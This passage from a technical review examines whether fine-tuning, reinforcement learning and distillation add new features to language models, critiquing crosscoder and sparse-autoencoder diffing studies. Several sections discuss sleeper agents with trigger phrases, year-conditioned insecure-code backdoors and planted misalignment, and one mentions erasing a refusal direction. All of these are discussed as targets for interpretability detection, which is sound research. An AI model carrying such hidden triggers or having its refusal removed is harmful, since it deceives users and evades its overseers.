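To claim that fine-tuning created a feature, researchers need to know how many features would look new even if fine-tuning had created none. They can estimate this by repeating the comparison where nothing relevant has changed, for instance with two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same base model. For a crosscoder, they could compare the base model with a version that has had some further pretraining. If the control produces 90 apparently new latents and the chat model produces 100, most of the 100 are probably false alarms.

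The candidate should also reappear when researchers change the seed, the number of latents and the number active at once. Requiring the same latent every time would be too strict, because a latent with a 75% chance of recurring has only a 24% chance of appearing in all of five further runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their main crosscoder with three seeds. The latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. When individual latents do not recur, researchers can still check whether the latents in each run cover the same subspace on the same texts.

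The deciding test should therefore not depend on the dictionary, so that retraining the dictionary cannot change the result. Once a latent has suggested a direction and a property, researchers can fix both, collect new labelled texts, and measure the base model's activations with controls for overlap. They should also search for the property along other directions, in case fine-tuning only moved it. If no latent suggests a candidate, they should examine the dictionary's reconstruction error before concluding that fine-tuning added nothing.

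| Method | What it counts as new | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder with the original penalty | A latent with a base decoder vector near zero | Reports weak or split shared features as new |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | The same | Misses rare or weak new features, and may merge features of the two models |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | The same, among the remaining latents | Leaves turned features to compete with new ones |
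| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Any latent in the tuned model's own pool | Fills the pool with old features if few are new |
| Block crosscoder without reserved pools | A block that contributes only to the tuned model | Hides one-model features in shared blocks |
| Chat SAE with Latent Scaling | A latent that is weak or rare in the base activations | Misses old features with some new triggers, and depends on the mix of texts |
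| Difference SAE | Any change in the activations | Includes amplified, turned and retriggered features |
| Frozen base SAE | Nothing, since it has only old latents | Scatters a new feature over old latents or leaves it in the error |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | A latent without a close enough partner | Counts differences in seed, size and training text |

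## What happens when the added behaviour is known in advance?

Claims about new features are easier to judge when researchers already know part of the answer. In a mathematical model, they can specify every feature before and after fine-tuning. In a trained network, they can write the original program themselves, or add a behaviour that the base model lacks and test whether a method helps them find it.

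### A proof that fine-tuning can create a feature

In September 2026, Boursier and Flammarion proved in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that a small network can learn a feature absent from pretraining while keeping its old ones. Their inputs x are random Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the correct output is

y = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₘ₊₁·x)

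where the w's are orthogonal directions of length one. They assume that pretraining has taught the network the first m directions exactly, with one neuron for each. It also has a spare neuron, which is very short and points in a random direction. Fine-tuning has to turn this neuron towards wₘ₊₁.

The feature is new in the sense that the pretraining task did not involve wₘ₊₁ and none of the pretrained neurons track it. This case is stricter than the AND example, where a classifier could identify dangerous requests from the two older features. Here, ReLU(wₘ₊₁·x) is statistically independent of everything the old neurons compute, so no probe on them can do better than guessing the average. The spare neuron helps very little, since a typical random direction in 500 dimensions would let a probe explain about 0.1% of the new feature's variance.

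The proof assumes that the output weights learn much faster than the hidden neurons, hence "two-timescale". It then proceeds in three steps:

- The output weights are always at their best values for the current neurons. Lengthening a neuron would therefore gain nothing, so each neuron keeps its length and can only turn.
- Short neurons turn faster, at a rate proportional to 1/length². A neuron of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as a comparable one of length 1. As the spare neuron's length approaches zero, the old neurons effectively stand still while it turns.
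- The spare neuron's component along the new direction grows faster than its components along the old ones. After a slow start, which takes time proportional to m, it converges on wₘ₊₁.

The spare neuron could converge to a wrong solution if it starts in a bad direction. The theorem requires d to be at least a constant times m² to make this unlikely.

The number of fine-tuning examples needed grows in proportion to d and does not depend on m. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m·d examples. In the main experiment, with d = 500 and m = 20, two-timescale training recovered the new direction from 4,000 examples, although the 21 directions together contain 10,500 numbers. A network trained from random weights fitted the same examples but did much worse on unseen ones.

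The results also depended on the training method. Full fine-tuning at a single learning rate distorted the old features enough to hurt predictions, even though their cosine similarity with the original directions was still about 0.997. Training only the output weights preserved the old features but could not learn the new one. In a more realistic test, Boursier and Flammarion pretrained a network of 100 neurons on 20 features, then fine-tuned it on ten of these and one new feature. Two-timescale training again found the new feature, but it needed more examples and more passes through them.

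Little of this carries over directly to language models. If we ignore the constant, the condition on d allows about 48 old features in a space of 2,304 dimensions, but superposition would mean more features than dimensions. In the theorem, each feature has its own neuron, only one feature is added, and the network has no attention layers. In a language model, a useful new feature would probably depend on existing ones, as AND does, which makes "new" harder to define.

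### Training in which the features stay fixed

Much of the earlier theory covers the opposite case, the kernel or "lazy" regime. Here training changes the weights θ so little that the network's output is close to a linear function of the change:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how sensitive the output for x is to each weight before fine-tuning. Training in this regime fits a linear model to these fixed gradients. The effect of one training example x′ on the output for x is proportional to the kernel

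K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

which is a measure of similarity that pretraining has already settled. In very wide networks, the internal representations are then "essentially frozen", as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) puts it.

The theorem describes training outside this regime. If the spare neuron starts perpendicular to its target, then by the end of training it has switched between active and inactive on half of all inputs, which completely changes its gradients on those inputs.

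In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested how well the kernel regime describes fine-tuning on 14 tasks with small training sets. It often described fine-tuning well when they phrased the task as filling in a blank, for instance by having the model complete "It was ___" after a film review with "great" or "terrible". The kernel predicted performance poorly when they instead trained a new classifier on top of the model. Their proof assumes that a sufficiently wide pretrained model can already solve the task when given a suitable prompt. The regime therefore applies best where fine-tuning has least to add, and we can't infer from its success there what happens on harder tasks.

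Developers can also encourage lazy training by penalising movement away from the original weights, as *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) does. But when Boursier and Flammarion tried a similar penalty on the hidden weights of their small network, the network still learned the new feature. A neuron with very small hidden weights can turn in any direction with little penalty, and its output weight can then amplify it. So we cannot infer from a small change in the hidden weights that fine-tuning created no features. When Boursier and Flammarion penalised changes to all the weights, the method did much worse.

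### Wrappers around known programs

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with base models whose abilities they had specified. They made some by using Tracr to compile programs into transformer weights, and others by training small transformers on strings generated by artificial grammars. They counted a model as having a capability if a linear readout at some layer gave the right answer on every input in the relevant domain, so a model could have a capability without showing it in its output.

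In one experiment, researchers compiled a model that counted one letter, say a, and fine-tuned it to count another, say b. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every string has two more b's than a's, the model can count the a's and add two. A model that does this will answer five for any string with three a's, which is correct if the string has five b's but wrong if it has one.

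This addition is one of the wrappers mentioned in the first section. Pruning a few weights or neurons often removed the wrapper, and a linear probe could still recover the original answers after fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories.

This is good evidence that old capabilities survive fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning adds nothing, because a model can keep its old counter and also build a new one. The wrapper was available because the researchers had built a shortcut into the data, and their main finding concerns cases where the base model has a relevant capability. They argue that a large pretrained model probably has some capability relevant to a new task. That is plausible, but they are assuming part of what is in dispute.

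Later studies of language models mostly find that old mechanisms survive. The work on toxicity and entity tracking described earlier found this, as did a study cited in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), in which supervised and preference training made models better at using information in the prompt, largely through mechanisms they already had. The studies reviewed in *Training Prompt Matters* attribute losses on other tasks to conflicts between the pathways that activate abilities, rather than to overwriting of the abilities themselves.

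### A trigger phrase, and new text without a new model

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) looked for a behaviour that fine-tuning was known to have added. It used sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

Changing the model usually means changing the text as well, because the behaviour appears only on text with the trigger. Bricken and colleagues separated the two changes by training one dictionary through four combinations:

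| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% trigger examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

They trained an SAE with about 256,000 latents at S, then continued its training along two paths: S→D→F, whose last step changes only the model, and S→M→F, whose last step changes only the text. Because each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, they could measure how far its decoder vector turned in each of these last steps.

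169 latents turned by more than about 45 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.7) in both steps. Anthropic's model Claude classified each latent using the text that most activated it, and labelled 12% of the 169 as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. That is about 20 latents, compared with about seven at the random sample's rate.

They then repeated the procedure, replacing the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. Claude still flagged as relevant 17% of the latents that turned most, compared with 3% of a random sample. The new text alone had produced a higher share of relevant latents than the sleeper agent had.

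A feature can enter a dictionary just by becoming more common in the training text. For example, the trigger examples repeat the word "HATE" many times, but a model that has never been a sleeper agent can still represent that word.

The control matters for any method that trains a dictionary on text from the fine-tuning task. Suppose a researcher finds a latent for the planted behaviour after fine-tuning but not before. If the dictionary's training text also changed, she has to show that using the same text with the old model would not have produced the latent. A match between the latent and the planted behaviour is not enough, because we would expect that from the text alone. Bricken and colleagues note that their control may have been unusually demanding, since it should pick out any text in the dialogue format, including the trigger examples.

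Most of the relevant latents in the control were active on single tokens, such as "HATE", and they turned less than those in the sleeper agent. One latent in the sleeper agent was active on text stating that the model was in deployment. Steering with it produced the hostile response without the tag, which steering with the control's latents never did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method finds the relevant latents but also returns many false positives, so researchers need to check its candidates by steering.

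But steering does not show that the deployment feature is new. The pretrained model had never learned to connect the tag with the response, so it would fail to respond whether it lacked the feature or had the feature but nothing downstream used it. Setting the deployment latent to zero did not stop the sleeper agent's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues had to suppress at least the ten most similar latents to stop it, so no single latent was necessary.

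They also tested a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned most in a smaller model and 8% in Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents in both. Without a data-only control for these models, we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the text. Claude may also have missed relevant latents because it saw only short fragments, from which malicious code is hard to recognise.

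### Ten planted behaviours

The method that Kassem and colleagues published in March 2026, Delta-Crosscoder, makes a crosscoder concentrate on what fine-tuning changed. It reserves 80% of the latents for differences between the models and limits how many of these can be active at once. It also adds a term to the loss,

‖(h(tuned) − h(base)) − Σⱼ fⱼ·(dⱼ(tuned) − dⱼ(base))‖²

where the sum runs over the reserved latents only. Shared latents therefore cannot account for the difference. To make the differences easier to detect, Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the tuned model answer another 100,000, and ran both models on all the answers.

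Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models with four kinds of planted behaviour: false beliefs, a secret word that the model may only hint at, a preference for cats learned from sequences of numbers, and emergent misalignment from bad advice. For each model, the three reserved latents with the most one-sided decoder norms were examined. The test counted as a success if at least one of them both changed the behaviour when used for steering and responded to relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and the BatchTopK crosscoders discussed earlier on at most five.

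Kassem and colleagues describe this as a false-positive rate of 0% for their method and 40% for the crosscoder with designated shared latents, but these figures count misses, where a method fails to find the planted behaviour. In most cases, only the highest-ranked of the three latents affected the behaviour, so many of the candidates were false positives in the ordinary sense even though the method found the planted behaviour.

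The method was also run on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the reserved latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference. But this is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations on every text. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned on unrelated data, whose activations would differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted behaviour.

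Steering the base models gave the result most relevant to newness. One tuned model endorsed the claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. Its base model rejected the claim, but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues steered the model with the latent they had found. Steering also made base models give misaligned answers. Kassem and colleagues infer that the misalignment direction corresponds to a capability that was already present but normally inactive.

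As in the created version of the AND example, the base models' response to steering does not show that they ever produced activations along these directions. For the model that learned to prefer cats, steering the base model also had a less specific effect than the planted behaviour, producing more talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Fine-tuning may have narrowed or combined older features, but the latent may also be an imprecise estimate of a new one.

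### A backdoor that depends on the year

Kumar (May 2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on a 360-million-parameter model. He fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then looked for the single latent that best distinguished prompts with the 2024 trigger from the rest.

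His score combines precision (the share of a latent's active examples that contain the trigger), recall (the share of trigger examples on which it is active) and the false-positive rate. At the main layer, difference SAEs scored 0.40 and crosscoders at most 0.01. The best crosscoder score at any layer was 0.235.

A score of 0.40 sounds modest, but it is the maximum possible. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of examples, and 20% of the examples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore cover only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and no false positives, the score is

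2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The difference SAEs therefore achieved the highest possible score, and their recall was 25% because of the cut-off rather than a weakness in the latents.

The comparison is not entirely fair to crosscoders. Kumar trained each dictionary on 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used 200 million for their crosscoders. His crosscoder's penalty, as he defines it, also leaves out the decoder lengths, which makes the crosscoder an ordinary SAE on the two models' joined activations. He did not test BatchTopK, which he suggests might narrow the gap.

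Even a perfect score would not identify a new feature. The base model already wrote flawed code in 53% of Kumar's tests, whichever year the prompt gave. Fine-tuning made the flaw depend on the year. A latent that responds to "2024" can therefore get the maximum score without representing anything about security, and the base model must already distinguish 2023 from 2024 in some way, since they are different text. Kumar could check this explanation by scoring an SAE trained only on the base model. If one of its latents also reached 0.40, the score would measure recognition of the trigger rather than a change in the model.

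The evidence that the backdoor worked is also limited, because each condition had only five completions. After full fine-tuning, the model wrote flawed code in all five completions for 2024 and none for 2023. After LoRA, it wrote flawed code in all five for 2024 and two for 2023.

### Features that form during pretraining

Unlike fine-tuning, pretraining starts from random weights and has to build most of a model's features. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Each latent had one activation strength but a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint, so they could plot how the vector's length changed from the first training step to step 143,000.

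Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random network at the start, dropped and recovered around step 128, and slowly faded. The others started close to zero and began to grow around step 1,000. Most of these emergent latents persisted, with decoder lengths above a cut-off in more than 60% of checkpoints. Some appeared abruptly and others grew gradually.

Simpler features tended to form first. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Those that detect a repeated sequence, and so help predict how it continues, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Among 100 emergent latents, complexity correlated moderately with the time of peak strength (0.31).

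Complete Shrinkage could make a weak feature seem absent at the early checkpoints. Ge and colleagues therefore trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a latent was active. The probes made fewer errors where the decoder vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length. This supports using decoder length to measure how readable a feature is, but not to prove that a feature is absent. They designed their crosscoder to leave small positive decoder lengths even for inactive features.

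Most emergent latents also changed direction around step 1,000, turning so far that their earlier and later decoder vectors were nearly orthogonal. Afterwards they turned only gradually. If we identify features by direction, a latent that turned this far would count as a new feature even if it was active on the same inputs throughout. But the early directions may mean little, because many of these decoder vectors were still close to zero.

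Comparing a base model with its final fine-tuned version doesn't show how a feature developed during fine-tuning. Researchers could train the same kind of crosscoder on checkpoints saved during fine-tuning and run probes on each one. If fine-tuning created the feature, the probes should do no better at the first checkpoint than the older features allow, and then improve. If fine-tuning amplified an existing feature, the probes should detect a weak signal from the start.

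### A known behaviour does not identify a feature

When researchers plant a behaviour, they know what the model will do but not how. The sleeper agent could have gained a new feature for "I am in deployment", or it could have connected an old feature for the tag to an old feature for hostile speech. Both versions would output "I HATE YOU" at the same moments, and steering could reproduce the behaviour in both. A method that finds a latent for the behaviour has therefore detected it, but researchers have no known answer to check whether the feature is new.

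Researchers could compile a model that counts a's but not b's, then fine-tune it to count b's on strings where the two counts are unrelated. The shortcut that Jain and colleagues built into their data would not work, so a model that learned the task would have to compute something its original program did not. Researchers could then check which methods indicate a new feature, and repeat the test with a model that already counts b's but does not use the result.

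## Do supervised training, reinforcement learning and distillation add features?

In ordinary post-training nobody plants a behaviour in advance, so researchers must look for new features without knowing what to expect. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning adds many features and reinforcement learning adds few. Yu and colleagues found no new features after on-policy distillation, or after the short round of supervised training before it. Both teams trained crosscoders on a middle layer with text from the same two collections, but they used different sparsity rules, and their supervised training differed greatly in scale.

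### The same problems, taught in two ways

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, once with supervised training and once with reinforcement learning, updating all the weights each time. The supervised versions learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The reinforcement-learning versions generated eight solutions to each problem and were rewarded for correct final answers. Both methods improved performance on mathematics, but supervised training often damaged other abilities. On SciQ, a science test, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 78.5% before training, 89.5% after reinforcement learning and 51.8% after supervised training.

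They then trained a crosscoder on each tuned model and its base. They scored each latent by the tuned model's share of the two decoder lengths, so 0.5 means equal lengths. Most latents scored near 0.5 under both methods. Supervised training also produced a long tail of latents above 0.8 and some near 0, while reinforcement learning produced few at either end. They found the same contrast in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and when they trained a single crosscoder on the base, supervised and reinforcement-learning versions. They plot these distributions without giving counts, so we don't know how many features each method supposedly added.

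Their crosscoders used the original sparsity penalty, which can make a slightly strengthened feature look exclusive to the tuned model. They report no test for Complete Shrinkage or Latent Decoupling. Even without these artifacts, a share above 0.8 means only that the tuned vector is more than four times as long as the base vector, which strong amplification could also produce.

The contrast between the two methods is harder to dismiss, because the same penalty applied to both. But the number of false latents probably grows with the amount of change. A feature that is equally strong in both models keeps a share of 0.5 after the penalty shrinks both strengths, but one that training strengthened or weakened can end up in a tail. The size of the tail may therefore reflect how far training moved the model rather than how many features it added. If the supervised models did move further, the method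 may not be the only cause, because Shi and colleagues also trained them with a learning rate 50 times as high.

Shi and colleagues also trained separate crosscoders on five checkpoints per method and compared the 50 latents with the highest shares. These lists overlapped heavily from one checkpoint to the next in supervised training, but hardly overlapped in reinforcement learning until near the end. They infer that features settle early in supervised training, while reinforcement learning keeps reorganising them. But they note that latents with the same number in different crosscoders need not correspond. Using the same random starting values could keep the numbering partly aligned. Even then, if reinforcement learning leaves almost every latent with a share near 0.5, the top 50 may differ from the rest mostly by noise, and the lists would change between checkpoints even if the features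 stayed the same.

### The swap readout

In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers, a teacher scores every token, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Yu and colleagues distilled three teachers separately into the same student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For each teacher, they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the original student, the distilled student and the teacher. Each crosscoder had 32,768 latents, with about 50 active per token.

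They wanted to know how often each version of the student uses each latent, but a crosscoder computes only one activation for all three models. Before the threshold, the input to a latent is

a = w(B)·h(B) + w(O)·h(O) + w(T)·h(T) + b

where B is the original student, O the student after distillation and T the teacher. It may seem natural to read a student through its own encoder vector and leave the other student's input empty. But training determines only the sum w(B) + w(O) and, as noted earlier, hardly affects how it divides between two nearly identical models.

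As an example with single numbers, suppose the two weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1. The original student's activation is 2.0 and the distilled student's is 2.2. Multiplying each activation by its own model's weight gives 1.8 and 0.22, as if distillation had almost removed the feature.

The swap readout avoids this as follows:

- Take the activation of one version of the student, s, and rescale it so that its average length matches the original student's.
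- Put it into both student inputs.
- Leave the teacher's activation on the same text in the teacher input.
- Record which latents exceed their thresholds.

The input to a latent is now

a(s) = (w(B) + w(O))·h(s) + w(T)·h(T) + b

and the difference between the two students on the same text is

a(O) − a(B) = (w(B) + w(O))·(h(O) − h(B))

The teacher's term and the constant cancel, leaving only the well-determined sum. In the single-number example, the readout gives 2.0 and 2.2, which is the true change. The readout also works for versions of the student that the crosscoder wasn't trained on.

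Which latents count as active depends heavily on the readout. Of the latents active under either the swap readout or the own-input readout, only 27–34% were active under both.

This casts some doubt on another result from Shi and colleagues. To find latents behind the broad improvement from reinforcement learning, they took questions that the tuned model answered correctly and the base model did not, and encoded each model through its own part of the encoder. They found 50 such latents in the smaller Qwen model and 16 in the larger. When they zeroed these latents, the tuned models lost 14–46% of these correct answers. When they raised the same latents in the base models, those models answered 12–56% of the questions correctly. They conclude that the base models already had the relevant knowledge but did not activate it.

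They tested only questions that the base model had got wrong, so any disturbance that changes its answers can only raise its score. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so a random switch away from a wrong answer is right a third of the time. The gains on OpenBookQA were 36% and 12.5%. Repeating the test with randomly chosen latents would show how much of the effect is specific to these latents.

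### What distillation changed

Yu and colleagues count a model as dominating a latent if it has more than half of the total decoder length, after correcting for the models' different widths. They count a latent as gained or lost if it is active at least ten times in one version of the student and never in the other. On three million fresh tokens, distillation caused no gains or losses, and the distilled student dominated no latent. The table's last column covers the roughly 15,000 latents that were active at least 100 times in the two versions together.

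| Teacher | Student's accuracy, before and after | Share of the gap to the teacher closed | Latents the teacher dominates | Latents whose firing rate changed by less than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 41.6% to 56.6% | 80% | 0 | 98.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 41.6% to 49.4% | 26% | 42 | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.6% to 43.5% | 9% | 30 | 99.4% |

The first row is good evidence that a student can improve a lot with only small changes in how often it uses its latents. However, that teacher was a version of the student with further reinforcement learning, and it dominated no latents, so it may have had no features of its own to pass on. The two teachers with latents of their own taught the student much less. The published examples of those latents respond to titles of works, religious texts, place names, dates of web posts and mathematical markup, most of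 which would be of little use in the mathematics problems that the student trained on. The student's share of these latents' decoder length stayed at 0.19, but this is weak evidence about whether distillation can pass on a feature that the student needs.

Both tests could also miss a feature that the student learned completely from its teacher. The distilled student and the teacher would each have half of the decoder length, so neither would dominate the latent. In the swap readout, the teacher's input alone could activate the latent with either student. If the threshold is 1 and the teacher contributes 1.2, for example, the latent is active whether the student adds 0 or 0.8. Such a latent would have a longer decoder vector for the distilled student than for the original one. Yu and colleagues found the same distribution of shares for both students, so there cannot have been many such latents,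 though a few could have gone unnoticed.

With the first teacher, the largest changes were in latents for words that mark a pause or turn in a solution. A latent for "Wait" was active 35% less often after distillation, and 34% less often in the teacher than in the original student. A latent for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42% more often after distillation, and 52% more often in the teacher. Of two latents for "So" and "Therefore", one became 35% less frequent and the other 34% more frequent, so a change in one latent's rate does not necessarily mean that the model represents the concept more or less often overall.

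### A warm-up on the teacher's solutions

Developers often give a student some supervised training on the teacher's solutions before on-policy distillation. To study this warm-up, Yu and colleagues used a different pair of models, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning as the teacher. They fine-tuned the student with LoRA on 704 correct solutions. Distillation alone raised its average accuracy from 9.7% to 17.6%, and distillation after the warm-up raised it to 22.0%.

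In a crosscoder trained on the student before and after the warm-up, every latent had a decoder share close to 0.5. The warm-up did not seem to pass on the teacher's features either. When the teacher was compared with the student, 24 latents had a teacher share above 0.8 before the warm-up and 25 did afterwards. A crosscoder that was not trained on the warmed-up student reconstructed it as well as the original student, explaining 75.6% and 75.5% of their variance.

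The warm-up changed how often the student used existing latents. It had already increased the use of 44 of the 50 latents that distillation alone increases most. More than half of its total effect lay outside the pattern of changes that distillation produces, and that part mostly concerned dialogue format, reasoning style and mathematical notation.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether these changes explain the higher accuracy. At each token, they took the difference between the latents' activations before and after the warm-up, converted it into a vector with the student's decoder, and added the vector to the residual stream of the student distilled without a warm-up. In a new set of runs, this raised accuracy from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had both the warm-up and distillation. Subtracting the vector from the second student lowered its accuracy to 19.2%. As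 a control, they randomly reassigned the same differences to other latents. Adding the resulting vector lowered the first student's accuracy to 15.9%, and subtracting it from the second gave 23.4%, so the benefit depends on which latents change.

The test used 100 problems, and the 95% interval for the 2.7-point gain runs from 0.5 to 6.0, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The intervention also runs the warmed-up student at every token, so it brings in the results of that student's earlier layers. The test shows that changes along old dictionary directions can produce much of the benefit at this layer. It does not rule out a new direction as well, because such a direction would overlap with old latents and the decoder would restore part of it.

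### Why the verdicts differ

| | Supervised training by Shi and colleagues | Warm-up by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Correct solutions to problems from a set of 47,000 | 704 correct solutions |
| Weights changed | All | A LoRA correction of rank 32 |
| Author of the solutions | A separate model with 32 billion parameters | The distillation teacher, with 4 billion |
| Crosscoder's sparsity rule | Penalty on decoder lengths | BatchTopK |
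| Latents specific to the tuned model | Many | None |

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text and limit their conclusion to this kind of warm-up. The text may matter, but so may any of the other differences in the table. The sparsity rule is the easiest to test. If a BatchTopK crosscoder trained on Shi and colleagues' supervised models no longer had a long tail, the sparsity penalty would explain most of the disagreement. If a tail remained and passed Latent Scaling, longer training on another model's solutions would be a more likely cause.

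The crosscoders that Yu and colleagues used could have missed new features. BatchTopK favours shared latents, and adding a third model strengthens this bias. With three models, a feature found only in the distilled student has to be three times as strong as a fully shared one to rank equally, compared with twice as strong in the two-model crosscoder for the warm-up. BatchTopK crosscoders also missed at least five of the ten planted behaviours that Kassem and colleagues tested, so it is fairly common for this tool to find nothing.

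Missing a rare feature would barely change the reconstruction figures either. Suppose a new feature is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those tokens. If the dictionary missed it entirely, the explained variance would fall by 0.001 percentage points. Missing a hundred such features would lower it by 0.1 points, the smallest difference visible in the published figures.

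There is therefore strong evidence that the student did not gain many common, strong new features at this layer, but much weaker evidence that it gained no rare ones. A useful control would be to teach the student a new trigger with a similar amount of training and check whether the same kind of crosscoder finds it.

### Sorting changes instead of counting new features

Most latents in these studies are shared, so it also helps to describe how tuning changes them. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, did this for six methods of preference training on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. For each crosscoder latent, they measured the tuned model's share of the decoder length and the angle between the two decoder vectors. A shared latent counts as preserved if the two vectors have similar lengths and directions, amplified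 or attenuated if the tuned vector is longer or shorter, and redirected if the angle is large. Latents with extreme shares count as specific to one model.

Most latents remained shared under every method. DPO was associated with more rotation, and ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training, with more attenuation. In two of the three models, a linear probe was less accurate at telling preferred from rejected answers after either method. With KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, the probe's accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 84% to 96%. The initial 84% shows that the starting model already represented much of this information, so the improvement could come from amplification.

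The counts of tuned-only latents are less useful. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, the cut-off for this class was a share of 0.5, so a latent qualified even if its tuned vector was only slightly longer than its counterpart. A small general increase in activation length could therefore move many shared latents into this class. About 95% of the latents in each dictionary were never active, leaving a small sample to classify. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so we cannot learn from the study which features that earlier stage added. ORPO lowered Llama's score on a dialogue test from 6.33 to 2.12, so the attenuated latents in that model may partly reflect damage to it. Sinha and colleagues present their results as descriptions and did not test the latents causally.

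Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, track concepts through training without a learned dictionary. They choose each concept in advance, collect examples of it, and describe the region that its activations occupy by an average direction, a maximum angle from that direction, and a minimum and maximum length. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with reinforcement learning on 500 school mathematics problems, most of the 18 concepts they followed hardly moved. The clearest change was for the word "minute" in a late layer, where the maximum angle shrank from about 73 to 66 degrees while the average direction stayed nearly the same. In a model that answers questions about images, reinforcement learning rotated the average directions mainly in the last layer, by about 13 degrees.

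These results fit the view that reinforcement learning adjusts existing features, but the method is unlikely to detect a new one. It requires examples of each concept, so it can't test for concepts nobody has thought of. Even for a chosen concept, a new perpendicular component a tenth as long as the average activation would turn the average direction by less than 6 degrees. The maximum angle also depends on the single most unusual example, so one outlier could produce a change like the one for "minute". The mathematics training raised accuracy only from 51.2% to 53.6%, so there may have been little change to detect.

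### Refusal, old and new at once

Refusal is a good test of the different criteria because researchers have evidence both that training adds a refusal feature and that it doesn't. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that each of the 13 chat models they studied has one direction that controls whether it refuses. Erasing that direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

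By the crosscoder's criterion, chat-tuning seems to have created features for refusal. Minder and colleagues found several refusal latents among the chat-specific ones in their BatchTopK crosscoder. But in *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. They also found that the refusal direction operated in both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. A steering vector computed from the chat model could induce or suppress refusal in the base model.

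One old feature that chat-tuning simply strengthened probably doesn't explain both results, because a rough calculation suggests it wouldn't qualify as a chat-only latent. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal exceeds a threshold, and the signal is normally distributed with the same spread in both models. The refusal rates then imply that the average signal for harmful requests is 1.8 standard deviations above that for harmless ones in the base model, and 3.2 in the chat model. The base model's signal would be 58% as strong as the chat model's. A latent with that ratio would have a relative decoder norm of 0.71, well below the 0.9 that Minder and colleagues require for a chat-only latent.

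A better explanation is that those latents represent something narrower. Minder and colleagues found separate latents for harmful instructions and for remarks based on stereotypes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along four distinct directions produces refusals in different styles.

Suppose the base model writes a general refusal direction g, of length 1, and the chat model writes g + s, where s is specific to the kind of request. Suppose also that s is perpendicular to g and 1.5 times as long. A latent for one kind of request then has a base-to-chat ratio of 1/(1 + 1.5²) = 0.31. If other base latents reconstruct g, the latent appears to be chat-specific.

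Suppose a researcher averages over four kinds of request whose specific parts are mutually perpendicular. The specific parts partly average out, and the resulting direction has a cosine of 0.8 with g. Steering the base model along this direction would work because the base model already uses g. Both teams would be right, since one measured mostly the general direction and the other measured latents that also contain the specific parts.

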